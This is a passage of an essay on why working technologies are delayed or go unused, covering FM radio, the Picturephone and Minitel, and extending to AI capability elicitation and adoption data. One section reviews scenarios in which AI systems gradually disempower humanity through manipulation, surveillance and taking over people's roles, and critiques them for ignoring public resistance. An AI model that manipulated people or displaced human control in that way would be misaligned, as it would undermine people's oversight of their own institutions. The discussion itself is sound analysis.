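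AT&T had no such power in Germany, where the electrical company AEG showed a tape recorder to the public the same year that Hickman had his machine. Americans learned from German equipment after the Second World War, and by 1948 Ampex, then a small company in California, was selling tape recorders to studios. AT&T's decision therefore delayed tape recording for American buyers by perhaps ten to fifteen years, and the company lost its chance to lead a new industry.

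Answering machines took much longer. The first magnetic ones reached the American market in 1953 but did not sell widely until the 1980s. AT&T caused part of that delay too, since it could generally forbid customers to attach other companies' devices to its lines until a federal ruling in 1968. But the early machines were also bulky and expensive, and Clark, in a survey of American audio technology, attributes the slow growth of magnetic recording to social and economic factors in general.

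This was a delay in Winston's sense, caused by an institution protecting itself. It also fits Dafoe's argument about competition. AT&T could leave a valuable invention unused because it had no domestic rival that might use it first.

### FM radio

The American engineer Edwin Howard Armstrong patented a practical system of wideband FM radio in 1933. AM stations transmit sound by varying the strength of a radio wave. Lightning and electrical machinery also affect that strength, which listeners hear as crackling. Armstrong varied the frequency of the wave instead and designed receivers that did not respond to changes in strength, which removed most of the noise. His system needed a much wider channel for each station, but it could carry a greater range of sound.

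Armstrong first took FM to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made radios and owned the NBC network. RCA let him test it from the Empire State Building in 1934 and 1935, then asked him to remove his equipment because it wanted the space for television. He built his own station in New Jersey. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, allowed commercial FM from January 1941 on frequencies between 42 and 50 megahertz. Americans had bought about 400,000 FM sets by the time the war stopped production.

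In June 1945 the FCC decided to move FM to a higher band, eventually 88 to 108 megahertz. Existing FM sets could not receive the new frequencies, and stations had to replace their transmitters. The FCC's main reason was that signals in the old band might bounce off the upper atmosphere and interfere with distant stations, particularly in years with many sunspots. Armstrong and many other engineers thought the FCC was exaggerating the problem. Part of the vacated band went to television, in which RCA had invested heavily.

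FM's new band had real advantages. At 0.2 megahertz per station, it has room for 100 channels, while the old band had room for 40. Interference from distant stations is also less common at the higher frequencies. The move set FM back by several years but gave it more room to grow later, so the harm it did does not prove the common claim that the move was sabotage.

The FCC also let station owners broadcast the same programmes on AM and FM. Most FM stations belonged to companies that already had an AM station, and these companies had little reason to pay for separate FM programmes. Few listeners had reason to buy an FM radio to hear what they could already get on AM, and many families were saving for a television. The number of FM stations fell from around 700 in 1950 to about 530 by the mid-1950s. Armstrong spent years suing RCA and other manufacturers over his patents, and killed himself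 in 1954.

Regulators later helped revive FM. The FCC approved a standard for stereo broadcasts in 1961, and in the mid-1960s it began to limit how much AM programming a station in a large city could repeat on FM. Many stations filled the open airtime with rock albums or classical music. By the end of the 1970s, Americans spent more time listening to FM than to AM.

West Germany had moved much faster. An international agreement in 1948 left it with very few good AM frequencies, so its broadcasters began building FM stations in 1949, and manufacturers soon included FM in ordinary radios. The physics was the same in both countries, but FM eased a shortage of frequencies for West Germany's existing broadcasters, while it mostly threatened to cause problems for those in the United States.

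FM was therefore delayed in American broadcasting, which supports Winston's point that a new medium spreads faster when it suits established institutions. It was also partly redirected. While the public ignored FM stations, the US Army used FM in its tanks, and American television used it for sound.

### How radio became one-way

Most FM listeners could not transmit, because the radio industry had decided in the 1920s that the public would only receive. Radio began as wireless telegraphy, which ships, armies and companies used to exchange messages. Thousands of American amateurs built sets that could both send and receive. In 1912 Congress restricted these amateurs to short wavelengths, which experts then thought were nearly useless, and the government shut down their stations during the First World War.

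After the First World War, manufacturers wanted to sell radios to people with no technical training. Williams emphasizes the cheap, simple home receiver that companies had developed by the mid-1920s, which turned wireless telegraphy into broadcasting. A receiver costs less than a transmitter, takes little skill to use and doesn't interfere with the neighbours' radios. Companies could make money by selling receivers and later from advertising.

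If every household had transmitted at will, the stations would have drowned each other out, so somebody had to share out the frequencies. But a government could have set some aside for local groups to talk to one another. Radio also did not have to be a private activity at home. In Nazi Germany, the party organised compulsory group listening, with receivers in the streets. Williams concludes that broadcasting seems "predestined by the technology" only because people have forgotten the decisions that produced it.

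Manufacturers and governments redirected radio away from two-way use in the 1920s, but police forces, taxi companies and amateurs kept using two-way radio. Some seventy years later, mobile phones brought it to almost everyone as a paid telephone service.

### AT&T's Picturephone

AT&T held back Hickman's recorder because it seemed to threaten telephone calls. But by the early 1970s it had spent about half a billion dollars on research and development for the videophone, which would have made calls more valuable.

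In 1936 the German post office opened a public video call service between Berlin and Leipzig. A call cost about a fifteenth of the average weekly wage. The post office closed the service in 1940 because of the war. AT&T opened video booths in New York, Washington and Chicago in 1964. A picture call then needed as much transmission capacity as 125 ordinary calls, according to Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket* (1964). A three-minute call cost between $16 and $27, and AT&T had closed the booths by 1970.

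On 30 June 1970 the mayor of Pittsburgh used an improved Picturephone to call the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa, who was about a block away. Commercial service began the next day with 38 sets at eight companies. Bell Laboratories had already devoted an issue of its magazine to the system, and its executive vice president, Julius Molnar, introduced the Picturephone as "a new way of communicating".

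AT&T charged $150 for installation and $160 a month, more than $1,000 in 2020 money, according to TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020). The monthly fee included 30 minutes of calls. A customer who used exactly 30 minutes paid $5.33 a minute, the same rate as the cheapest call from the 1964 booths, but only for local calls. Each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile.

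AT&T expected the Picturephone to have 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. After a year, Pittsburgh had 33 sets, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, and AT&T gave up national marketing in 1973. Engadget puts the number in use that year at about 450, less than half of one per cent of the forecast for 1975. By July 1974, Pittsburgh had five sets, according to an AT&T account quoted in BizTech (2017). AT&T's corporate historian, Sheldon Hochheiser, later called the Picturephone the company's "most famous failure".

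AT&T blamed the Picturephone's failure on its cost. Big Think adds that signing up was pointless unless somebody you wanted to call also had one. When Pittsburgh had 33 sets, a subscriber could call 32 others, so the monthly fee came to $5 for each set they could call, and many of those were in the subscriber's own company. Lower prices would have attracted more subscribers, which would have made the service more valuable, but AT&T never got that cycle started.

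A. Michael Noll, who had worked at AT&T and later became a professor of communication, disagreed. He concluded in *Anatomy of a failure* that neither technology nor cost had much to do with the failure, and said elsewhere that "people simply didn't want it". Some people in his lecture audiences told him they would like to see the person they were calling, but very few wanted to be seen, and a number would have paid extra not to have video. Bunk's *A Prehistory of Zoom* summarises similar conclusions by the communications scholar Hannah Spaulding, who points to worries about privacy and to the pressure on women to keep themselves and their homes presentable.

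These explanations are compatible, but later events count against Noll's claim that cost hardly mattered. He was writing in 1992, when AT&T had just introduced a videophone for $1,500. Once people were already paying for smartphones with cameras and internet connections, video calls cost almost nothing extra, and hundreds of millions of people started making them. In 2020, the pandemic gave many of them a pressing reason to do so. Still, plenty of people prefer an ordinary call or keep their camera off in meetings, which supports part of Noll's argument.

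Noll also blamed AT&T's market research. He thought that once senior managers had committed to a product, a large company would distort its studies until only the favourable findings remained. This is an insider's opinion, but it would help explain a forecast that was wrong by a factor of more than two hundred.

Lipartito (2003), in *Picturephone and the information age*, uses the episode to ask what failure means socially. Whether the Picturephone counts as a failure depends on when one asks. Although customers had rejected it by 1975, since 2020 it has looked more like an early version of something ordinary. AT&T abandoned the device, but video calling itself was only delayed, and it came back without AT&T's special lines, monthly charge or control.

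The case fits Winston's suppression stage badly, because the strongest institution in American telecommunications was pushing the invention and its customers held it back. It fits better with his account of companies that try to create a need, which he considers the least reliable kind of social necessity. His list of failures includes laser-disc video and Polaroid's instant home movies.

### A format that stayed marginal

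Some inventions work as intended and still fail to spread in most places. Videotex sent pages of text and simple graphics from a central computer over the telephone line to a screen in the home. In Britain, the Post Office opened a videotex service called Prestel in 1979, but it never reached 100,000 subscribers. In the United States, the newspaper company Knight-Ridder closed its Viewtron service in 1986 after losing about $50 million. Both services let people read news and bank from home more than a decade before most of them had heard of the web.

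France was the exception. From the early 1980s the state telephone authority gave away millions of terminals, called Minitels, that customers could use instead of the printed phone directory. This avoided the Picturephone's problem, because a company that set up a service on Minitel had a large audience from the start. *From Information to Communication* attributes Minitel's success to design decisions that let users turn a system for distributing information into one for communicating with each other. Minitel's planners had not expected this, but chat services became some of its most popular and profitable uses.

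Videotex became a national institution in France but remained a minor curiosity elsewhere, mainly because the French government was willing to pay for the terminals. Outside France, companies abandoned it before people had used more than a little of what it could do. Most of its functions became common later through the web, which eventually replaced the French system, Minitel, too. France closed Minitel in 2012.

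### Whether anyone can see a social need in advance

The obvious objection to Winston is that social need explains very little, because historians can easily find it or deny it once they know whether an invention succeeded. Video calling did not spread in 1975, so a historian can say that there was no real need for it. If it had spread, the same historian could have pointed to large corporations with scattered offices, expensive air travel and the 1973 oil crisis.

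Some of Winston's examples are open to this charge. He says navies needed radio because the new "Dreadnought" battleships steamed into action out of sight of one another. But if he means the type named after HMS Dreadnought, the Royal Navy launched that ship in 1906, ten years after Guglielmo Marconi applied for his first radio patent. If he means large armoured warships in general, navies had operated them since the 1860s, so the need existed for more than thirty years before the invention.

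Winston once used his model to make a forecast. In his 1998 book he judged that holography, which produces three-dimensional images, was very close to the invention stage. According to Staley, he thought that several prototypes already existed and that Western culture's fascination with realism might provide the social necessity. Twenty-eight years later, holograms are common on banknotes and bank cards, where they make forgery harder, but hardly anyone watches holographic films at home. The failed forecast suggests that Winston's theory gives little help in recognising a need beforehand, though one failure doesn't refute it.

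People in the industry have not been much better at predicting which inventions would succeed. In 1991 a column in the Los Angeles Times called the videophone "a sucker's bet". It disagreed with enthusiasts who expected digital switches, data compression and solid-state cameras to make video calls as cheap as voice calls. The enthusiasts were right, but anyone who invested in videophones on their advice that year would probably have lost the money. RCA, which had helped to delay FM radio, misjudged its customers in the 1980s. It sold no more than 500,000 videodisc players in three years, according to the sociologist Patrice Flichy, while the videocassette recorder took over the market.

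Winston admits that causes are hard to establish when a need comes from society at large. His best reply is that something other than science has to explain the timing. Working telegraphs existed before the railways, and almost nobody wanted them. After the railways spread, people adopted telegraphs that drew on much the same science. The railways' signalling problem is also documented independently of the telegraph's success, so a historian doesn't have to infer the need from the invention. This reply is good for the telegraph but much weaker for photography or television, where the supposed need is a taste for pictures or a way of life that developed over a century.

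To test this fairly, a historian would have to establish the need from evidence that predates the invention's success, such as budgets, orders or complaints about existing methods, and also look for similar needs that no invention met. Winston's cases come mostly from media that came into wide use, so they cannot show how often a strong need goes unmet.

Determinists can reply that recording, FM and video calls all spread in the end. In the United States, each took roughly 40 to 50 years to go from a working system to ordinary use, if we use the answering machine as the measure for recording. The three cases support a weak determinism, the view that a useful medium will probably arrive eventually despite the institutions in its way. However, historians are more likely to write about media that eventually spread.

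Even if weak determinism is true, it doesn't predict when a medium will arrive, who will control it or what form it will take, which is what people were fighting over. Armstrong's basic FM patents had expired by the end of 1950, almost thirty years before FM overtook AM.

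## Why much of what computers and AI can do goes unused

AT&T had video calls working decades before most people wanted them, and its customers did more than any rival or regulator to hold them back. Computers and AI models also have many abilities that hardly anyone uses. Before an ability makes a difference to the world, it has to get through five stages:

1. The ability is latent. The system could do something, but nobody has yet got it to.
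2. Somebody elicits it, by writing better instructions, connecting tools or training the system further.
3. A company builds it into a product that works reliably enough to sell.
4. People adopt the product and use it in their ordinary work.
5. Their use leads to more or better output, such as cheaper goods or healthier patients.

Suppose a language model could spot dangerous combinations of drugs in patients' records. People might never think to try it. If a researcher does, a software company may still decide that the model makes too many mistakes to sell. A hospital may buy the finished product, but its doctors may switch off the warnings. Even if the doctors read them, patients may be no better off if pharmacists were already catching the same errors.

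The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, and both from adoption and diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. They reject technological determinism and expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

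### The same computer, 60,000 times as fast

In ordinary software, unused ability can be measured unusually exactly. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) rewrote a simple program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, or grids of numbers, until it ran about 60,000 times as fast on the same computer. Mytton's *Paper notes* gives the published figure as 62,806.

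Multiplying matrices of this size takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The computer used in an MIT course's version of the experiment could in theory do 836 billion a second and finish in about a sixth of a second. The first program, written in the popular language Python, took almost six hours. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, lists the running time after each change. The total speedup in the course version was slightly smaller than in the published one.

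| Version of the program | Running time in seconds | Times as fast as the first version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 118 |
| Compiler set to optimise | 54.6 | 385 |
| All 18 processor cores | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions added by the compiler | 0.70 | 30,272 |
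| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 |

Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, explains most of these gains. Python is slow because another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out each statement while the program runs. With C, a compiler translates the whole program into the machine's own instructions beforehand. Java combines the two methods.

The program repeats its calculation in three nested loops. Changing their order doesn't change the answer, but it does change the order in which the program uses numbers from memory. A processor fetches those numbers in blocks of neighbours. With the original loop order, the program used one number from a block and then jumped 4,096 places to the next number it needed, while with the new order it used neighbouring numbers one after another.

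The largest gain came from using all 18 of the computer's processor cores instead of one. Dividing the matrices into blocks then let the program reuse numbers while they were still in the processor's fast memory. For example, producing 4,096 results as a single row takes nearly 17 million memory accesses, while producing them as a 64-by-64 block takes about 528,000. Finally, the program used vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. The finished program reached only about 42 per cent of the computer's theoretical speed.

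### Why programmers leave the speed unused

Leiserson lists many qualities that programmers value more than speed, including correctness, reliability, clarity and the ability to run on different machines. He calls performance "the currency of computing" because programmers can trade some of it for these qualities. A short Python program is easy to write, check and change, whereas hand-written vector instructions are hard to read and may suit only one family of chips.

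Programmers also have to consider the cost of their own time. Suppose a programmer costs £50 an hour, a computer costs £1 an hour, and 16 hours spent rewriting a program's code would make a six-hour job almost instant. The rewriting would cost £800 and save about £6 each time the job runs, so it would pay for itself after 134 runs. For a monthly job, that would take more than eleven years. A company that runs the job thousands of times a day would recover the cost almost at once, which is why Google and Amazon take this kind of work more seriously than most companies.

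For decades, faster chips also made up for slow programs, as MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* recounts. While Moore's law held, programmers could often wait for the next computer instead of rewriting a slow program. IEEE Spectrum's *Software Engineering Can Save Us From the End of Moore's Law* describes one habit this encouraged. A programmer who needs software to recognise a spoken "yes" or "no" may adapt a program that already recognises thousands of words. If each such shortcut is 80 per cent as efficient as purpose-built code, twenty layers leave about 1 per cent of the possible efficiency (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012).

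The matrix experiment exaggerates how much speed people usually waste. Intel's ready-made library did the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, and most people who multiply large matrices in Python call a library like this instead of writing the slow loops. Leiserson himself told MIT CSAIL that most applications would not see gains like these. Still, plenty of software does jobs that have no fast library.

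Better hardware can also leave more speed unused. A newer computer had a theoretical maximum speed 5.5 times as high, but when Schardl ran the version that divides the matrices into blocks on it, the program was only about 1.2 times as fast. Writing new vector instructions by hand for that computer then made the program about 21 times faster.

These results count against the claim that people develop a technology to its limits. Programmers knew how to make software faster but usually had more important work to do. They gave up some speed for software that was cheaper, clearer and easier to change, so not all of the unused speed was wasted.

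### Electric motors in factories built for steam

An organisation can leave a capability unused for similar reasons. Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1899. They took roughly another two decades to reach 50 per cent.

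In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts and belts that drove every machine on a production line at the same speed. Owners therefore stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, according to History News Network. Many of the first factories to use electricity replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept this arrangement, so they gained little.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which factories began to do widely in the 1920s. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in a lighter single-storey building, and stop one for repair without stopping the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these changes also gave workers more autonomy and required new ways of hiring and training, which companies had to work out by experiment.

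David blamed much of the delay on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). Suppose an old steam factory costs $100 a day to run, while a new electric one costs $80 a day to run plus $30 a day to repay its construction cost. The owner of the old factory saves $10 a day by keeping it, even though electricity is the better technology. A competitor who needs a new factory will choose electricity if a new steam factory would cost nearly as much to build.

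This explanation implies that use would rise as old buildings wore out and growing industries put up new ones, and it did. It also shows how a technology can be common long before it has much effect. A count of motors in 1910 would not have shown that most factories still had the wrong layout for them.

David (1989) warned that the comparison between electricity and computers has many limitations if people take it very literally. The same warning applies to AI. A firm can start using a language model today on the computers it already owns, without waiting for a building to wear out. But it may still have to change who checks the work, who may see which records and who is responsible for mistakes.

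### Finding out what a model can do

Leiserson's team could calculate how much of a computer's speed was going unused, because its maximum speed follows from its clock speed and processor design. Nobody can calculate a similar maximum for an AI model, because developers don't program its abilities one at a time and have to find out what it can do after training it.

In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's models a set of arithmetic word problems, and it got 17.7 per cent right. When they added the sentence "Let's think step by step", the same model wrote out its reasoning and got 78.7 per cent right. Anyone who had tested it only without that sentence would have concluded that it was bad at arithmetic.

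That sentence makes much less difference now that developers train models to reason at length. Other methods of elicitation include giving the model a calculator or a web browser, showing it worked examples, and training it further on a few similar tasks.

Another method is to let the model try many times. If it has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. This helps only if somebody can tell which attempt is right. A programmer can often test each answer, but a patient who receives twenty different diagnoses has no comparable way to check them.

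A model that fails a test may therefore still have the ability being tested, since a better method might bring it out. Even when a model succeeds once, customers may not be able to rely on the ability. For the full-use thesis, this means developers cannot deliberately develop all of a model's potential abilities, because they don't know all of them.

### From a test to a dependable product

OpenAI has used the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI models can do and what people actually do with them. The term covers several different gaps. Some abilities are available to anyone who opens a chat window, but people seldom use them. Others work in a demonstration but fail too often for a company to sell them.

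Narayanan and Kapoor argue that test results often make this second group look more useful than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a real case takes judgement, and good lawyers can disagree about the right answer, so the tasks that would change the profession most are also the hardest to test.

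Their example of a failed product is a system that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is an excellent clue in old records but useless for warning a doctor who has not yet noticed the problem.

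Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that helps make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complicated models are harder to check, so organisations have a good reason to be slow to adopt them when an error could take away someone's freedom or life.

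A company can also learn from mistakes much faster in a simulation than in the real world. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but that took more than two decades because developers could not let thousands of cars crash to find out what went wrong.

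This part of the argument is stronger for medicine and driving than for programming. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but many software companies have since started using AI agents every day. A programmer can often test a change within minutes and undo it if it fails, while a wrong dose of medicine can't be safely tested on a patient or undone. Capable models are therefore likely to keep becoming useful products much faster in some occupations than in others.

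### What the adoption figures count

A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. That range is exactly a quarter of the range for hours, so it seems to rest on an assumption that AI makes each hour of use 25 per cent more productive, rather than on measured output.

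Generative AI had reached 40 per cent of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20 per cent in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how much people used each technology, and that a personal computer was expensive while a chatbot could be free. Trying a free website is indeed a much smaller commitment than buying a computer. But a low price also speeds adoption, so it would be a mistake to remove it from the comparison altogether.

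In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 4 per cent said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Two years later the figure was about 9 or 10 per cent. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 17 or 18 per cent. Most of that increase came from the new wording, which also covers uses such as emails and marketing. The figure has continued to rise under the new wording.

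The Census series counts any firm that uses AI, however little, so a restaurant whose owner asked a chatbot to write one menu counts the same as a software company whose staff use agents all day. Most American firms are very small, so the share of firms that use AI can differ a lot from the share of workers whose employers use it. Managers may also not know about all the AI use in their firms.

In economic research in early 2025, Anthropic matched conversations with its Claude models to a government list of the tasks in each occupation. People were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 per cent of occupations, and for at least three-quarters in only about 4 per cent. These figures leave out other companies' models, and they count a task the same whether it takes five minutes a month or half of every day. They also don't show how many of the remaining tasks Claude could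 have done, so they measure use but not how far it falls short of ability.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that after programmers adopted AI tools, coding activity rose by as much as 180 per cent, but releases, the versions of software that developers make available to others, rose by only 30 per cent. AI evidently increased the amount of code programmers wrote much more than the amount of software they released.

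Programmers may have spent some of the extra effort on experiments that they later threw away, or put more into each release. The other work needed for a release may also have slowed them down. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180 per cent. The time per release then falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77 of what it was, so the team can publish 30 per cent more. This agrees with the measured figure, which doesn't prove that this is what happened, but the example shows that a very large improvement in one task can produce a modest one overall.

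Releases are still an imperfect measure of output, because one release might correct a spelling mistake and another might save thousands of hospitals an hour a day. To measure the last of the five stages properly, researchers would need to know how much the software was worth to its users.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

One objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI can help with its own adoption, whereas an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. An AI agent can write the code that connects it to a company's records, translate old programs into a modern language and answer employees' questions about how to use it. A sufficiently capable agent could also work with the same email and documents as a new employee. The company would then have much less to reorganise before it benefited.

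AI products have spread quickly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and revenue at the leading AI developers has kept rising very fast in 2026. If we read Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that hardly anyone will use or pay for AI for decades, these figures are strong evidence against that view.

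Their forecast is about economic effects, which neither number measures. A weekly user may ask only one question a week. Revenue is better evidence because a business that keeps paying presumably expects some benefit, but it includes trials and subscriptions that hardly anybody uses, and it leaves out free use. Their forecast that these effects will take decades will look wrong if the hours people spend working with AI rise steeply in the next few years and productivity across the economy rises with them. It will look better if companies keep spending more without producing much more.

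AI is most likely to speed up the stages done mostly on a computer. In the example of software releases, if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other 64 per cent of the work would remain, so output could rise by at most 56 per cent (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). If AI also did the testing and the paperwork, output could rise further. But a model can't give itself permission to read patients' records, accept legal responsibility for an error or make a drug trial's participants get better sooner. Managers and governments could relax some of these limits, though they will often have good reasons to keep them.

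Much of a company's knowledge is also in its employees' heads. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI developers will therefore have to learn each industry's work separately, and sometimes each firm's. An agent that could watch people work and ask sensible questions would weaken this argument, if employees were willing to teach a system that might replace them.

Even successful automation may add less economic value than people expect. When a machine takes over a task, the task usually becomes cheap, and people turn to work that the machine cannot yet do. If AI made first drafts of contracts almost free, clients would pay little for drafts and more for a lawyer who could negotiate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the tasks AI must do to automate the economy will keep changing. This makes sudden full automation less likely, but it could still happen if AI learns new tasks faster than people can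 move to them.

### Public reactions that AI risk scenarios leave out

Some forecasts of catastrophe also move too quickly from what AI could do to what will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two scenarios in which AI gradually harms humanity. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until society collapses. In the other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles.

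Jedlička credits both scenarios with considering society as well as technology. But he objects that they include only positive feedback, in which one harm makes the next more likely. They leave out the negative feedback when people notice a harm and do something about it, so in both scenarios society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He regards this as a form of technological determinism.

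He suggests several processes that could change the outcome. People may organise against AI, and others may organise to defend it. Countries may adopt it at very different speeds, or commit to systems that are hard to replace. Some people may grow attached to AI, while others reject it because they feel pushed into using it. All of them will act on what they believe about AI, so some of their forecasts may be self-fulfilling. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI. This could happen before such AI exists.

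He is right that scenarios should not simply assume that nobody will resist. A related model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" to AI's progress apart from limited resources. That assumption is reasonable for finding out what would happen without opposition, but anyone who treats the result as a forecast needs a further reason to think the opposition will be weak.

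Jedlička's processes could also make matters worse. People who are attached to an AI companion may vote against limits on it, and a government that believes its rival is close to a breakthrough may remove safety rules to catch up. Like the critics Dafoe answers, Jedlička treats an invention as an open door that people may decline to enter, an image he takes from the historian Alex Roland. His list of processes does not by itself settle whether competition would force people to adopt AI.

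The timing of resistance also matters, because workers can put pressure on a government by striking only while employers need them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will become less necessary. An answer to their scenario therefore has to show that people would recognise the danger and organise while they still had the power to change course.

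## When people decline a technology they could have

Public resistance has sometimes stopped a technology that already worked. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 1990 Italy had closed all four of its reactors. Cases like this count against the retention claim that people do not give up technologies they use. But abandoning a technology, or not building it, is evidence of restraint only if somebody could have had it and had a reason to want it.

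Restraint means deciding to delay, limit or forgo something one could pursue and has reason to want. Most businesses that turned down the Picturephone were not showing restraint, because they saw little use for it. Von Neumann forecast that people would control the climate, but nobody does, largely because nobody knows how. American factory owners who kept their steam engines after 1900 were not showing restraint either, since they had no objection to electricity and were waiting for old buildings to wear out.

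The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product because its customers might sue would not qualify, since it is protecting itself. In 2023 the group published three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger.

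### Geoengineering, nuclear power and deliberate infection

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer harvests might cost up to another $100 billion a year.

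Scientists held geoengineering back long before any government had to decide on it. Until 2006 they had an informal taboo against writing about it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published one, and by 2009 there were more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, funding agencies followed their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against particular projects. A British team planned to spray water from a balloon through a one-kilometre hose, but its funders postponed the test in 2011 because they thought the team had not talked enough with the public.

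Heninger thinks large countries will not use geoengineering without outdoor experiments that measure its risks. His colleague Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that opponents object to such experiments partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but that this evidence is missing because of opposition to the research. That opposition may be weakening, since in 2025 a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that the European Union is still wary.

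The benefit of solar geoengineering is also disputed. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, explains why its author has come to doubt even the research, partly because he thinks climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies. If he is right, the technology offered less benefit, so there was less temptation to use it.

France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy gets none from reactors of its own. The United States never banned new reactors, but its regulator kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. AI Impacts' companion study on nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended the delays and higher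 costs or whether they arose because the regulator had no stake in getting plants built.

To estimate what Americans gave up, he supposes that a fifth of their electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear plants instead of coal. With better regulation, he thinks, nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. If the plants replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year. Power companies had already replaced much of their coal with gas by 2022, so the larger benefits are no longer fully available.

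The German figures are firmer because they describe closures that took place. Angela Merkel's government decided to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last German plants shut in April 2023. Economists whom Heninger cites found that closing the first half of them led each year to $1.6 billion in added operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths from air pollution. Germans gained about $0.2 billion a year from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents.

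The third study, AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), is about a faster way to test vaccines. Researchers in an ordinary vaccine trial wait for some of the volunteers to catch the disease, but in a human challenge trial they infect the volunteers on purpose, which takes fewer people and about two months. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for such trials, but researchers did not run one until several vaccines had approval.

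Ethics committees, which American hospitals and universities call institutional review boards, can stop a trial. Congress created the system in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. A board can expect public disgrace if it approves a harmful trial but gets little credit for approving a successful one. Nobody can appeal against its decision, so its members have good reason to be cautious.

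Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought the vaccines two months earlier, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A cruder comparison of deaths before and after vaccination gives 20,000 lives. Both figures depend on researchers finishing their preparations by July 2020, but the same study gives eight months as the shortest preparation time. A team that started in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, would have been ready in September and had results in November, the same month as Pfizer's ordinary trial. The bioethicist Alex John London argues in *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs* that researchers would still have needed ordinary trials to show that the vaccine was safe for old and sick people, because nobody would deliberately infect them.

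### Who would have collected the money

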